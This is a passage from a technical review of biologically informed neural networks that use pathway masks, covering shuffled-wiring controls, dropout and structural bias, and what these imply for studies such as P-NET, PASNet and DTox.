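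PathExpSurv, a network by Hou and colleagues for predicting survival, is trained in two stages to find new genes for known pathways. The first stage uses only the database's connections, which gives each pathway's unit a role related to its name. The second allows all connections and continues training under a penalty. Genes whose new connections remain strong become candidates for membership in the pathway. But a gene's connection can be strong because the gene correlates with a known member, so each candidate needs a separate test.

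### Genes without a pathway

A masked network can only explain its predictions with the pathways in its database. In *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish 3,318 people with inflammatory bowel disease from 480 people without it. Their data covered 23,177 genes, but 15,219 had no pathway in KEGG, another public database. To avoid discarding two thirds of the genes, they connected all 15,219 to a single "dummy" unit. The other 280 hidden units shared the remaining 7,958 genes, about 28 each on average.

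Verplaetse and colleagues also connected each gene to only one of its KEGG pathways, chosen at random. A pathway of 40 genes, each listed in four pathways, would keep about ten of them, and another random draw would probably leave it with a mostly different ten. A high score for one of these units would therefore provide little evidence about the full pathway.

This choice was reasonable for prediction, the study's purpose. The table gives the AUC of several models. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5.

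| Model | Interactions between genes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single variants | none | 0.728 |
| Pathway network with all curves made linear | none | 0.717 |
| Network without a pathway layer | none before the output | 0.753 |
| Pathway network, one pathway per gene | within a pathway | 0.758 |
| Pathway network, all KEGG connections | within all shared pathways | 0.756 |
| Network with a dense hidden layer | any | 0.743 |

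Most of the advantage over linear models appears without a pathway layer. The network in the third row can respond nonlinearly to the variants within each gene but only adds up the effects of different genes, and it reaches 0.753. Adding the pathway layer raises this by 0.005, less than the standard deviation of either network's result over repeated cross-validation (0.012 and 0.007). Verplaetse and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence that genes interact in this disease, but the good prediction in this study is very weak evidence for interactions within pathways, and even weaker evidence for the KEGG grouping.

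Other databases have different gaps. Selby and colleagues found that studies used KEGG and Reactome equally often, followed by the Gene Ontology and MSigDB, but that few had trained the same network with several databases. For organisms other than humans, annotation is often automated and less reliable. Most networks use simple lists of pathway members, which leave out whether a gene activates or inhibits its pathway.

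### Overlapping pathways and filler nodes

Most networks keep all the connections in the database, which avoids random assignment but leads to overlapping pathways. In the extreme case, two pathways have the same genes and feed the same broader process, so the mask gives them identical connections. Swapping all their weights then swaps their scores without changing the network's output, so the pathway named in the explanation depends on the random initial weights. Pathways that share most of their genes have nearly the same problem, and broad pathways compete with their own parts as the nested groups do in Percival's example.

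A common remedy is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. When two pathways overlap, dropout makes the network more likely to use both. This may make the scores more stable, but each pathway gets credit for information that the other also contains.

Reactome's hierarchy also has branches of different lengths, while a layered network needs every path to have the same number of steps. P-NET fills the gaps with nodes that have one input and one output, but each node applies its curve to the signal. With the S-shaped curve tanh, a weight of 1 and no offset, three filler nodes turn a signal of 1 into 0.57 and a signal of 2 into 0.63, so a twofold difference between two patients shrinks to 12%. Training can adjust the weights to reduce this effect, but a pathway on a short branch still reaches the output through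 steps that have no biological counterpart. DrugCell uses direct connections that skip layers, which are harder to program but leave the signal unchanged.

### Unlabelled units

Some networks contain hidden units that do not represent any pathway. Of the networks Selby and colleagues reviewed, 35 have fully connected hidden layers in addition to the named ones. If such a layer comes after the pathway layer, all information still passes through the named units, but their effects are harder to separate. Four of the networks put unlabelled units in the same layer as the pathway units, which lets information bypass them.

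*Integrating pathway knowledge with deep neural networks to reduce the dimensionality* (Gundogdu, Loucera and colleagues, 2022) compares networks with and without such a bypass. The networks were trained to recognise 16 types of mouse cell from gene activity, using 92 signalling pathways. In a second test, they had to retrieve cells of the same type from different experiments. The retrieval score in the table is the mean average precision, which is 1 if all the matching cells come first in the results.

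| Units in the first hidden layer | Accuracy in recognising cell types | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unlabelled | 0.825 | 0.378 |
| 100 unlabelled and 92 pathways | 0.810 | 0.419 |
| 92 pathways | 0.813 | 0.314 |
| Pathways only, after tuning | not reported | 0.474 |

All three networks recognised cell types about equally well, so the pathway units were sufficient for that task. In retrieval, the pathway network did worst until its settings were tuned. The last row shows that good retrieval did not require the bypass. It does not show that networks without unlabelled units are better, because Gundogdu and colleagues report tuned results only for those networks.

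For the mixed network in the second row, a ranking of the 92 pathways would cover only part of what the network computes. Ablating all the unlabelled units together is an easy way to check how much the ranking misses. If the network still performs well, the named units carry most of the relevant information, but if performance collapses, even a perfectly stable ranking leaves out much of the explanation. The same check would be useful for the dummy unit in the bowel-disease network.

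### Whether a unit tracks what it is named after

*Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues, August 2026) compared named units with measurements of what they stood for. One of its two tests used simulated data on how quickly a plant's buds grow out, which depends on sucrose and the hormones auxin, cytokinins and strigolactones. The network received data on 1,600 genes and had a subnetwork for each of the four substances, connected to the correct genes. It learned to predict only the growth time and never received the levels of the substances.

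After training on 1,994 simulated plants, three of the four units tracked their substance closely, with absolute correlations of 0.93 for sucrose, 0.88 for auxin and 0.87 for cytokinins. The correlation for strigolactones was only 0.15, even though that unit was also wired correctly. Variation in strigolactones has little effect on growth in this simulation, so tracking it would have improved the network's predictions little. When Kontolati and colleagues changed each unit's value and measured how the prediction responded, the strigolactone unit had the smallest effect. This low score correctly reflected the role of strigolactones in the simulation, but the unit's value was not a measurement of them.

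The signs of the correlations also changed between random starts, so a higher value of the auxin unit could mean more auxin in one trained network and less in another. A reader therefore cannot tell from a unit's value alone whether its pathway is more or less active.

The other test used real data on 693 lines of maize to predict flowering time from about 20,000 genetic markers. Each of the roughly 1,000 hidden groups stood for a gene. Kontolati and colleagues connected each gene to markers that were statistically associated with its activity, rather than taking the groups from a pathway database. Many of the most influential units correlated with the measured activity of their gene, although the network had not trained on these measurements. But the unit for zap1, a known flowering gene, had the second-highest influence and barely tracked the gene's activity. Kontolati and colleagues consider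 influence the more reliable measure of importance. For zap1, however, the influence may reflect another effect of the assigned markers, for example through a neighbouring gene.

### Three separate claims

Claims of good prediction, familiar top-ranked pathways and new discoveries need different evidence, but papers in this field often present them together as if each supported the others.

Good prediction on new patients shows that a network has learned something useful about the outcome, but showing that the grouping helped also requires a comparison with suitable alternatives. Selby and colleagues found that 56 of the papers compared their network with a traditional method such as logistic regression, 54 with a neural network without biological wiring, and only 22 with another biologically informed network. There is no standard benchmark, and the choice of baseline can make a result look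 better than it is. For instance, many dense baselines combine all types of data at the first layer, which can put them at a disadvantage regardless of the pathways. Selby and colleagues conclude that biologically wired networks often predict as well as dense ones or better, with far fewer connections. Many wirings could produce this benefit, so a comparison with a network that has the same number of random connections tests the grouping more directly.

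The maize network predicted better than the standard linear method in most comparisons, with only about 139 lines for training. The gains varied across types of maize, and the network generalised poorly to sweet corn and tropical lines when these were missing from the training data. Kontolati and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.000002 for the overall advantage, but the comparisons are not independent because they reuse many of the same lines. This result concerns the accuracy of flowering-time predictions, which does not depend on the names given to the hidden units.

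Earlier research linking a method's top pathways to a disease is only slightly reassuring, because such links are easy to find after the fact. Still, a method that missed every known cause of the disease would be suspect. In their breast cancer study, da Costa Avelar and colleagues selected the most informative KEGG pathway for each of five tumour subtypes. They found earlier research linking four of them to cancer, and proposed the fifth, the breakdown of the amino acids valine, leucine and isoleucine, as a possible new biomarker. They supported this proposal with a study in which women with more of these amino acids in their blood had a lower risk of breast cancer. Cancer research is so extensive that similar support could probably be found for many of the other 181 pathways. Four matches out of five mean little without knowing how many there would be for five randomly chosen pathways.

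A second group of patients provided better evidence. Only one of the five pathways was again the most informative for a subtype, but the other four still ranked 2nd, 3rd, 8th and 19th out of 186. The amino-acid pathway also separated patients with longer and shorter survival in both groups. This makes a real association more plausible, though da Costa Avelar and colleagues did not test the pathway experimentally.

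Selecting inputs before training and filtering results afterwards are both common practices, and both make familiar results more likely. The maize network recovered four known flowering genes, but it only had to rank candidate genes whose activity an earlier analysis had already linked to flowering time. Wysocka and colleagues describe how researchers can filter results by rejecting or flagging findings that conflict with existing knowledge, so that the final result agrees with it. This may remove errors, but it would also remove a correct result that contradicts the textbooks, and the agreement is then no longer evidence that the network works.

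A new discovery needs support from an experiment or other evidence that was not used in the network or its interpretation. MDM4 is the strongest example here because changing something in living cells can reveal a cause, while the patient data show only associations. *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, a 2026 review, still calls MDM4 only a potential therapeutic target. The maize study's new candidate genes have not yet been tested in this way. Selby and colleagues found few attempts to discover new pathway connections, and PathExpSurv is one of them.

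One confirmed gene is also too few to estimate how often P-NET's high-scoring genes matter. A laboratory would have to test a larger set of them alongside low-scoring genes, with the experimenters blinded to the scores. Even then, the experiments would test genes, not pathway units. MDM4 has its own inputs and unit in P-NET, so a model without pathway layers could also have identified it. To test a pathway unit, researchers could use the trained network to predict how disrupting several of the pathway's genes would change the unit and the output, then disrupt those genes in cells and compare the results with the prediction.

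## Replacing human groups with random ones

A pathway mask removes most of a network's connections and uses biological knowledge to choose which ones remain. Either having fewer connections or choosing them this way could explain why a masked network predicts well. To separate the two effects, researchers shuffle which genes belong to which pathway, keep the number of connections the same, retrain the network and compare the results. If the shuffled network predicts equally well, the accuracy does not depend on having the right pathways.

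Shuffled groups share almost no genes with the original groups. PASNet, a network that predicts whether a patient will survive for a long or a short time, uses 574 pathways averaging 49 genes each, drawn from 4,359 genes. A random set of 49 genes shares about half a gene, on average, with the pathway it replaces.

### What a shuffle keeps

The loosest shuffle places the same number of connections at random in the mask, so a pathway of 200 genes and a pathway of 5 may both end up with about 50. A stricter one keeps the size of each pathway but draws new genes for it. Swapping genes between pathways is stricter still, because it also keeps the number of pathways each gene belongs to. If gene A belongs to pathway 1 and gene B to pathway 2, a swap moves A to pathway 2 and B to pathway 1, unless either gene is already in the pathway it would move to. A fourth method leaves the mask unchanged and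 shuffles the gene names attached to it, so two pathways that shared ten genes still share ten, but different ones.

| Shuffle | Genes per pathway | Pathways per gene | Overlap between pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections placed anywhere | changes | changes | changes |
| New genes for each pathway | stays | changes | changes |
| Swaps | stays | stays | changes |
| Shuffled gene names | stays | passes to other genes | stays |

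In networks with several pathway layers, researchers can also shuffle the hierarchy, meaning the connections from specific pathways to broader ones.

The number of pathways per gene may matter a lot. In PASNet the average gene belongs to 6.5 pathways and the median gene to 4, so a minority of genes have many more connections than the rest. These probably include genes that biologists have studied intensively because of their role in disease. Giving these genes more routes to the output could improve prediction even if the pathways were wrong. So if the real mask predicts better than a shuffled one that evens out the number of pathways per gene, the grouping may not be the reason.

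An example from neuroscience shows how much the choice of control can change the result. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares a network that copies the wiring of a fly's visual system, with 45,669 units and about 1.5 million connections, with a randomly wired one. Both had to learn the direction in which an edge moves. At first, both started from weights already trained on the real wiring, and after five training steps the real network had a loss of 0.514 and the random one 0.698. When both started from the same random initialisation, the gap shrank to 0.002, in favour of the random network. The real network still had slightly lower average activity, but this difference also disappeared when Dhiman built the random network by swapping connections instead of placing them freely.

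Dhiman's experiment covers only five to ten training steps, so it provides little evidence about fully trained networks. It also used only 250,000 swaps, each moving two connections, so at least two thirds of the connections stayed where they were.

### Fifteen networks with shuffled pathways

The largest test of this kind on pathway networks is *Sparsity is All You Need* by Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025). They listed 20 models but could test only 15, because two had no available code and three lacked usable data.

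They trained each network 20 times with its real pathways and 20 times with shuffled ones, each time on a new random split of 80% training and 20% test samples. The shuffle kept the size of each pathway but not the number of pathways per gene. Both versions used the same settings, which either came from the original code or were the best ones for the real pathways, so any advantage from the settings should have gone to the real pathways.

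None of the 15 networks predicted significantly better with real pathways than with shuffled ones, and three of them (MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN) predicted significantly worse. The averages for real and shuffled pathways never differed by more than 0.022.

The table gives six of the results. The C-index is the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order of survival, and R² is the share of the variation that the model explains. The ranges in the last column follow from the reported averages and standard deviations, assuming that all runs are independent.

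| Network | Measure | Real | Shuffled | Real minus shuffled (rough 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox-PASNet | C-index | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0 (−0.001 to 0.001) |
| P-NET | AUC | 0.899 | 0.896 | 0.003 (−0.011 to 0.017) |
| PathGNN | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.006 (−0.035 to 0.047) |
| PINNet | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0 (−0.040 to 0.040) |
| PASNet | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 | −0.008 (−0.050 to 0.034) |
| PathDNN | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 | −0.005 (−0.009 to −0.001) |

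A non-significant difference does not show that two networks are equally good. To argue for equality, one has to choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.02, and check that the range excludes it. By this standard, Cox-PASNet and P-NET predict about equally well with either wiring, but for PathGNN, PINNet and PASNet the real pathways could still be worth 0.03 or more. (These ranges are only a guide. Comparing the two versions within each split, as Caranzano and colleagues did in one of their tests, can be more precise, while reusing the same patients in every split makes the results look more certain than they are.)

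Some of these networks could hardly have shown a benefit from using real pathways. PASNet's AUC of 0.60 is close to guessing, so random pathways could not make it much less accurate. PINNet, which recognises Alzheimer's disease, has a dense part that receives all the genes and bypasses the pathway units. Shuffling the pathways leaves this part intact, and the network may not need the pathway units at all.

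The three wins for shuffled pathways are also small or inconsistent. In PathDNN, the shuffled version was ahead by 0.005. In DeepKEGG, which predicts whether a cancer will return, shuffling gained 0.022 for bladder cancer but 0.006 or less for the other five cancers, and for two of those the real pathways were slightly ahead. In MPVNN, the shuffled version did better on average over ten cancers, but individual cancers differed widely in both directions. For colorectal cancer, the C-index was 0.651 with real wiring and 0.746 with shuffled wiring, while for liver cancer it was 0.710 with real wiring and 0.598 with shuffled wiring. MPVNN covers only one signalling pathway, so the shuffle rearranged the links within that pathway. Caranzano and colleagues also ran several tests on each of 15 networks and do not mention a correction for multiple testing, so one or two of the significant results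 may be due to chance.

A single shuffled mask might be unusually good or bad, so Caranzano and colleagues made 30 shuffles for each of the five networks that trained quickly enough (PINNet, BINN, DeepKEGG, PathCNN and PASNet) and trained each shuffle 20 times. The original shuffle turned out to be typical. One can also rank the real mask against all 30. If the real pathways were no better than random ones, they would beat every shuffle with a probability of only 1/31, or about 3%. This is a fairer test than comparing 20 runs of the real mask with 20 runs of one shuffled mask, where a significant difference may only mean that the shuffle was unusually bad.

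They also tested whether a few very predictive genes were hiding the benefit of the pathways. When they removed the most predictive genes step by step, both versions got worse but still did not differ significantly.

### Three tests of P-NET

P-NET, the prostate cancer network, offers the best comparison between studies, because three teams have randomised its connections using data from the same group of about 1,000 patients. The first result contradicts Caranzano and colleagues. In *Reusability report*, Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) trained 30 networks with the real connections and 30 with permuted ones. The permuted networks had a significantly lower area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is high if a model finds most of the metastatic cancers with few false alarms. They concluded that the biological information in the pathways is important to P-NET's accuracy.

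All 60 networks trained on the same 807 patients and made predictions for the same 102. Only the random start varied, so the test shows the difference is larger than the variation between random starts. That variation was about 0.01 for the real network, so with 30 networks on each side, an AUPR difference of 0.01 would be almost four standard errors. But the difference might shrink or reverse with another 102 patients. Pedersen and colleagues also don't specify whether the 30 permuted networks shared one mask. If they did, an unlucky permutation could explain the drop.

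Caranzano and colleagues varied the patients as well as the random start. P-NET's AUC was 0.899 with real wiring, 0.896 with shuffled genes, 0.887 with a shuffled hierarchy and 0.892 with both shuffled. Real wiring scored higher in all three comparisons, as Pedersen and colleagues also found, but none of the differences is significant. The two studies are compatible if P-NET's real wiring has a small advantage in AUC, perhaps around 0.01.

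The third test comes from P-NET's developers. In the preprint *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the network and compared it with a sparse network that had the same design and number of connections, but with the connections chosen at random. They divided the patients into ten parts and used each part once for testing. P-NET had the highest median AUC, 0.91, but every model they tried had a median above 0.85, including a dense network, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary). These results also suggest that the pathways provide at most a modest benefit, though the preprint does not cite Caranzano and colleagues and so is not a direct reply to them.

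There is similar evidence from another network, DrugCell. According to Selby and colleagues, its developers compared it with an unlabelled network of the same depth and sparsity, and the two predicted drug response about equally well.

One possible reason is that these networks mostly use the effects of single genes. Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, trained P-NET on simulated data from two classes. Some genes differed between the classes in their average value, and others only in how strongly they correlated with each other, a difference that can't be detected by looking at one gene at a time. With 1,000 samples, strengthening the correlations made no difference in most settings. With 10,000 samples and no difference in averages, it raised the AUPR from 0.50, the level of random guessing, to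 0.88. Even with 10,000 samples, P-NET found fewer of the correlated genes when the single-gene signal was strong.

The prostate cancer data have only about 1,000 patients, so P-NET probably learns little from combinations of genes. For a single-gene effect, it hardly matters which unit a gene feeds, as long as its signal reaches the output. P-NET also makes a prediction directly from its gene layer, which bypasses the pathways. Shuffling would then reduce accuracy only slightly, even if the pathways in the database were all correct.

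### Whether sparsity explains the gain

Caranzano and colleagues conclude that pathway networks may predict well largely because they are sparse. Their main experiment cannot show this, because the real and shuffled networks are equally sparse. It shows only that the choice of connections made little difference. Testing the effect of sparsity requires comparing networks with different levels of sparsity.

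They did this for the same five networks, using random connections and removing 60% to 99% of the possible ones. The pathway masks remove 97% to 99% in most cases. PASNet's mask, for example, keeps 28,171 of about 2.5 million possible connections, or 1.1%. The pathways' level of sparsity was never significantly better than the best random alternative, and it was significantly worse for BINN and DeepKEGG. Caranzano and colleagues recommend choosing the sparsity like any other setting instead of taking it from a database.

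However, they compared the levels after the fact on the test data. The best of several levels on one test set looks better than it would on new patients, which puts the pathway mask at a disadvantage. They acknowledge that choosing a level for practical use would require separate validation data.

Whether sparsity helps seems to depend on the problem. In the bowel-disease study by Verplaetse and colleagues, the pathway networks predicted slightly better than the one with a dense hidden layer. In the prostate cancer data, Glettig and colleagues describe the performance of dense and sparse networks as similar, so neither sparsity nor biology added much. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "Sparsity is all you need", which is that good prediction by a pathway network is evidence for its pathways only if the network also beats random wiring of equal sparsity.

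### Agreement about important genes

Caranzano and colleagues also compared the explanations from networks with real and shuffled pathways. Of DeepKEGG's 100 highest-scoring features, 21 were known to be related to tumours when the network used real pathways, and 20 when it used shuffled ones. In PINNet, genes with a known link to Alzheimer's disease stood out in both versions. The complete feature rankings of the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.4 for PASNet and 0.56 for BINN, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They conclude that networks can find relevant genes without real pathways.

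That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. DeepKEGG's data sets have between 2,100 and 3,600 features. If a fifth of them were on the list of tumour-related genes, 100 features drawn at random would include about 20 from the list. The two versions could also have found entirely different genes, even though their counts of 21 and 20 are similar.

The rank correlations need a baseline, which is the agreement between two networks with the same real wiring and different random starts. BINN's correlation of about 0.56 would mean that shuffling its pathways changed a great deal if that baseline were 0.95, but nothing if the baseline were also about 0.56. PASNet's 0.4 is even less informative, because a network that barely predicts better than chance can't be expected to rank genes consistently.

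All these comparisons concern genes, proteins and other inputs, which keep their identity when the pathways are shuffled, whereas a unit called "DNA repair" then receives a random set of genes and no longer represents DNA repair. Because PathCNN's explanations score whole pathways, Caranzano and colleagues left it out of the comparison. The experiment therefore shows that real pathways may be unnecessary for finding important genes, but it does not test whether the scores of pathway units are meaningful.

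Two networks can predict equally well even if only one has meaningful units. Suppose a disease depends on the total activity of ten genes, all in the DNA repair pathway. With real wiring, one unit can add up the activity of all ten genes and pass on the result. With shuffled wiring, the ten genes may feed ten different units, and the output can add up those units' contributions instead. Both networks compute the same total, but only the first has a short explanation.

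### Steadier scores for named units

Glettig and colleagues looked at the pathway units directly. They trained P-NET and the random sparse network several times, then divided each unit's average importance score by the standard deviation of its scores across runs. They call this the signal-to-noise ratio. A unit with scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three runs has a ratio of 10, while one with scores of 0, 1 and 2 has a ratio of 1.

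Some of P-NET's units had very high ratios, especially in the layers with the most specific pathways. The random network had no such exceptionally steady units. Most of P-NET's units also had lower average importance, which suggests P-NET concentrates importance on a few pathways while the random network spreads it evenly. Glettig and colleagues take this as a sign that the connections represent relevant biology.

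The results for genes were different. The lists of the 20 highest-scoring genes overlapped most between runs for random forests and support vector machines. Both sparse networks had more stable lists than the dense one, but far less stable lists than these simpler models. P-NET's added stability for genes therefore seems to come mostly from sparsity, whereas its steadier pathway units may come from the real wiring.

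But something else could explain the steadier units. Glettig and colleagues don't say whether the random network kept the same connections in every run. If it received new ones each time, its 17th unit had different genes in each run and could not have had a steady score. The comparison would then show only that units score more steadily when their genes stay the same.

Even with fixed connections, the network built from real pathways and the random one differ in more than biology. Real pathways vary greatly in size, while random connections spread more evenly over the units. A unit that receives far more genes than its neighbours, or feeds many units in the next layer, may score high in every run because of its position. This is structural bias, the importance a unit gets from its place in the wiring regardless of the data. A random network whose units all have similar positions would have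 little structural bias, so none of its units would have unusually steady scores.

A steady score can also be uninformative because the pathways have become too similar. Da Costa Avelar and colleagues found that more dropout made the activities of their pathway units more repeatable across training runs, but also made the pathways more similar to each other. In the extreme case, all pathways would have the same activity in every run, so the activities would be perfectly repeatable but useless as an explanation.

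Glettig and colleagues also trained P-NET to predict whether tumour cells have a mutation in TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours, and checked the steadiest units. The results are largely convincing. The top gene was MDM2, which regulates TP53's protein, and the top pathway was a response to DNA damage that depends on that protein. But the third-ranked pathway in the same layer was the trafficking of AMPA receptors, a nerve cell process with no obvious connection to TP53. They did not report the same analysis for randomly wired networks. A random unit that received MDM2 might be just as steady, and comparing the two would show how much of a pathway's score comes from one strong gene.

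### Adding false connections to real ones

Another approach keeps all the real connections, adds some random ones and checks whether training affects the two kinds differently. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*. They used LEMBAS, a network that predicts how signalling molecules affect the regulators of a cell's genes, and whose connections stand for known interactions between molecules. For each combination of three data sets and three strengths of weight decay, they added 100 false connections to each of 50 networks.

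They then compared the sizes of the false and real weights after training, using a ratio that amounts to the average size of the false weights divided by that of the real ones. A ratio of 0 means that training removed the false connections, and a ratio of 1 means that it left both kinds the same size on average. The two kinds did not differ in size at the start of training. By the end, the ratio was below 1 in seven of the nine combinations, and stronger weight decay tended to lower it further.

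This is evidence that the data contain some information about which connections are real. If the biological wiring were no better than random, training should not give its connections larger weights than false ones. But the effect depends on the strength of weight decay. In the larger of the two experimental data sets, false connections did not have smaller weights at the two weaker strengths, one of which gave the best predictions. The effect was clearest in the third data set, which LEMBAS had generated, so the wiring was correct by construction.

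The result does not contradict Caranzano and colleagues. A false connection in LEMBAS joins a network whose real connections already account for most of the fit, so training can shrink it with little loss of accuracy. In a completely shuffled network, only false connections are available, and training may fit the data with them. Nordenstorm and colleagues consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a network, partly because a network could pass even if training shrank many real connections, as long as the false ones shrank more.

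### Experiments that could settle the question

One could test whether steady pathway scores in P-NET come from biology or only from fixed wiring by comparing the real mask with 30 shuffled ones. Swapping links between genes and pathways would shuffle the mask while keeping each pathway's size and the number of pathways each gene belongs to. One would then train a network with each mask, real or shuffled, from 20 random starts, keeping the mask fixed. If the real network's steadiest units were steadier than those of all 30 shuffled networks, the particular combinations of genes would be the likely reason. If the shuffled networks had equally steady units, steadiness would not be evidence for the pathways.

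A simulation could test whether small samples hide the benefit of real pathways. The researcher would create an outcome that depends on combinations of genes within real pathways, then train networks with real and shuffled pathways on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. If real pathways improved predictions only in the larger samples, sample size would explain why the comparisons on patient data found so little benefit. If they never improved predictions, the network's design would be preventing it from using correct pathways, even with enough data.

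Neither experiment would show that the pathways in the database are correct for living cells, because that requires an intervention. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (2026) points out that building known relationships between genes into a model amounts to claiming that related interventions have related effects, a claim that a suitable experiment can refute. The gene-disruption experiment suggested earlier for pathway units could include a shuffled network that was equally accurate on patients. If the real network predicted the effects of the disruptions more accurately, that would be evidence for its pathways that the patient data could not provide.

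## Repeated training and control data

Shuffling the pathways changes the wiring but not the data. Researchers can also keep the wiring and retrain the network from a new random start to see whether a unit's score is repeatable. Or they can train it on artificial data to see how much of the score comes from the unit's place in the wiring. Prediction accuracy doesn't measure either of these, because networks with very different scores can predict equally well.

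Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, examined both problems. In their networks, each hidden unit represents a protein or a set of related proteins, and each connection represents a regulatory relationship from public databases. In a living cell, a receptor on the surface passes a signal through a chain of proteins to transcription factors, which turn genes up or down. The network works in the opposite direction, passing the activity of the genes in one cell through units for transcription factors and signalling proteins to predict whether the receptor had received a signal.

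The group score of a single named unit is its node importance. To measure it, Fortelny and Bock raise and lower the unit's activity h by a small amount ε = 0.001 and record how the prediction f changes:

importance = |f(h + ε) − f(h − ε)| / 2ε

They ignore the sign because it varies at random between training runs, as it did for the hormone units in the plant simulation. The formula measures only the effect of small changes, so a unit on a flat part of its curve can score low even if switching it off would change the prediction a lot.

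### Two units with the same information

Fortelny and Bock first simulated a network in which two hidden units, A and B, were redundant because both received predictive genes. They generated 2,000 cells, half of them with a twofold change in the activity of these genes, and trained the network on this data 90 times, each time from a different random start. These repetitions are called replicates. Across replicates, the importance scores of A and B had a correlation of −0.79, so when one unit scored high, the other usually scored low.

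A linear example shows how training can make one of two equal units contribute more than the other. Suppose both units receive the same signal x, the correct output is also x, and each unit's contribution is its incoming weight times its outgoing weight. Unit A starts with both weights at 0.2 and unit B with both at 0.1, so their contributions are 0.04 and 0.01. The gradient for an incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight, and vice versa, so the larger weights grow faster. If the steps are small, training multiplies all four weights by the same factor until the contributions add up to 1, with A contributing 0.8 and B 0.2. Swapping the starting weights would swap these contributions without changing the accuracy. Weight decay doesn't even out the split, because it also shrinks all four weights by the same factor. As with two identical inputs, the data don't determine the split,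 which here depends on the random starting weights.

### Dropping units during training

Fortelny and Bock used dropout on the hidden units to make the scores repeatable. With 30% dropout, the correlation between the two redundant units rose from −0.79 to 0.99.

The linear example also shows why. At each step, dropout removes each unit with probability 0.3 and scales up the remaining ones to keep the average output the same. If A contributes everything, the network loses its whole prediction 30% of the time, compared with 9% if A and B contribute half each. For a signal with variance 1, the expected squared error is 0.43 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. Training with dropout therefore pushes the contributions towards an even split.

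A correlation of 0.99 means that A and B rise and fall together across replicates. That alone does not show that either unit has the same importance in every replicate, but Fortelny and Bock report that the scores as a whole also agreed better between replicates. The even split is still a convention. If a real cell sends its signal only through protein A, the explanation will be consistent across replicates but wrong.

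Fortelny and Bock also applied dropout to the inputs. In another simulation, three hidden units each received several predictive genes and three others received only one each. Ordinary training did not separate the two kinds of unit, probably because one predictive gene was already enough to predict well. With input dropout, the units with several predictive genes scored clearly higher, even after some of the connections had been shuffled.

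On real data from 1,735 T cells, a type of immune cell, the chosen dropout rate of 10% raised the median correlation between the scores of two replicates from 0.737 to 0.912. The median AUC hardly changed (0.984 without dropout and 0.982 with it). Without dropout, two networks that predicted almost perfectly could therefore still differ considerably in which proteins they scored as important.

### The advantage of hubs

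Dropout does not remove structural bias. Biological networks contain a few hubs, which have far more connections than other units and so have access to more of the input regardless of the data.

Fortelny and Bock measured this advantage with control inputs, artificial data in which every input predicts the answer equally well, so any difference in importance had to come from the wiring. They simulated a network with ten units in a lower layer and two above them, A and B. Unit A received input from two of the lower units and unit B from eight. B scored higher than A, and both scored higher than the ten units below them.

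They then trained the same network on data in which only some inputs were informative. Both units feeding A now carried information, but only a minority of those feeding B did. Comparing each unit's importance with its importance under the control inputs showed that A's score came from the data and B's from its connections.

Uncorrected scores can be misleading, as the T-cell network shows. Fortelny and Bock shuffled its connections and trained the shuffled networks on the control inputs, in which no gene is more informative than another. Known regulators of the T-cell receptor still ranked about as highly as in the real network. A researcher who checked these rankings against the literature would have counted them as a success. After correction with the control inputs, the real network was among those that ranked the known regulators highest, and the shuffled networks that did as well resembled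 it by chance.

### Retraining P-NET and DTox

P-NET's published scores came from one set of random starting weights. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) retrained the prostate cancer network 50 times with different starting weights and compared the results with the original. All the replicates predicted about equally well, so there was no reason to prefer the published scores to those of any replicate.

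Many units had similar scores in the original network and the replicates, but a considerable number did not. In the fifth and sixth layers, the unit with the highest score in the original network ranked second in the replicates. This change is small, but it matters because readers are most likely to remember the top-ranked unit.

The scores of DTox, a network that predicts whether chemical compounds are toxic, varied much more. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained it 51 times, once with the original random start and 50 times with new ones. Correlations between the scores of different replicates ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, but these are the extremes of 1,275 possible pairs and do not show how well a typical pair agrees. A correlation of −0.98 is too strong to be random noise. One network's scores are almost the reverse of the other's, which might reflect the arbitrary signs that led Fortelny and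 Bock to use absolute values. Either way, readers who each saw only one of these networks could draw opposite conclusions.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny also reviewed 25 biologically wired models. Only one study had trained its network in replicates, and only the DTox study had compared its explanations with those from shuffled labels.

### Perfect inputs and shuffled labels

Averaging many replicates reduces the effect of randomness in training but does not remove structural bias, because every replicate has the same wiring. Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore trained P-NET on two kinds of control data.

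The perfect inputs recorded every gene as mutated and amplified in every metastatic tumour, and as normal in every primary tumour, so any gene predicts the answer perfectly. The inputs for lost copies stayed at zero, so two of each gene's three inputs carried the information. The shuffled-label data kept the real genetic inputs, but with "metastatic" and "primary" assigned to the patients at random. A network can still memorise chance patterns, and a unit that receives more genes has more chance patterns to draw on.

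| | Perfect inputs | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on test patients | close to 1 | close to 0.5 |
| Scores of the top units compared with real data | much lower | on a similar scale |
| Correlation with the original scores | 0.25 | 0.48 |

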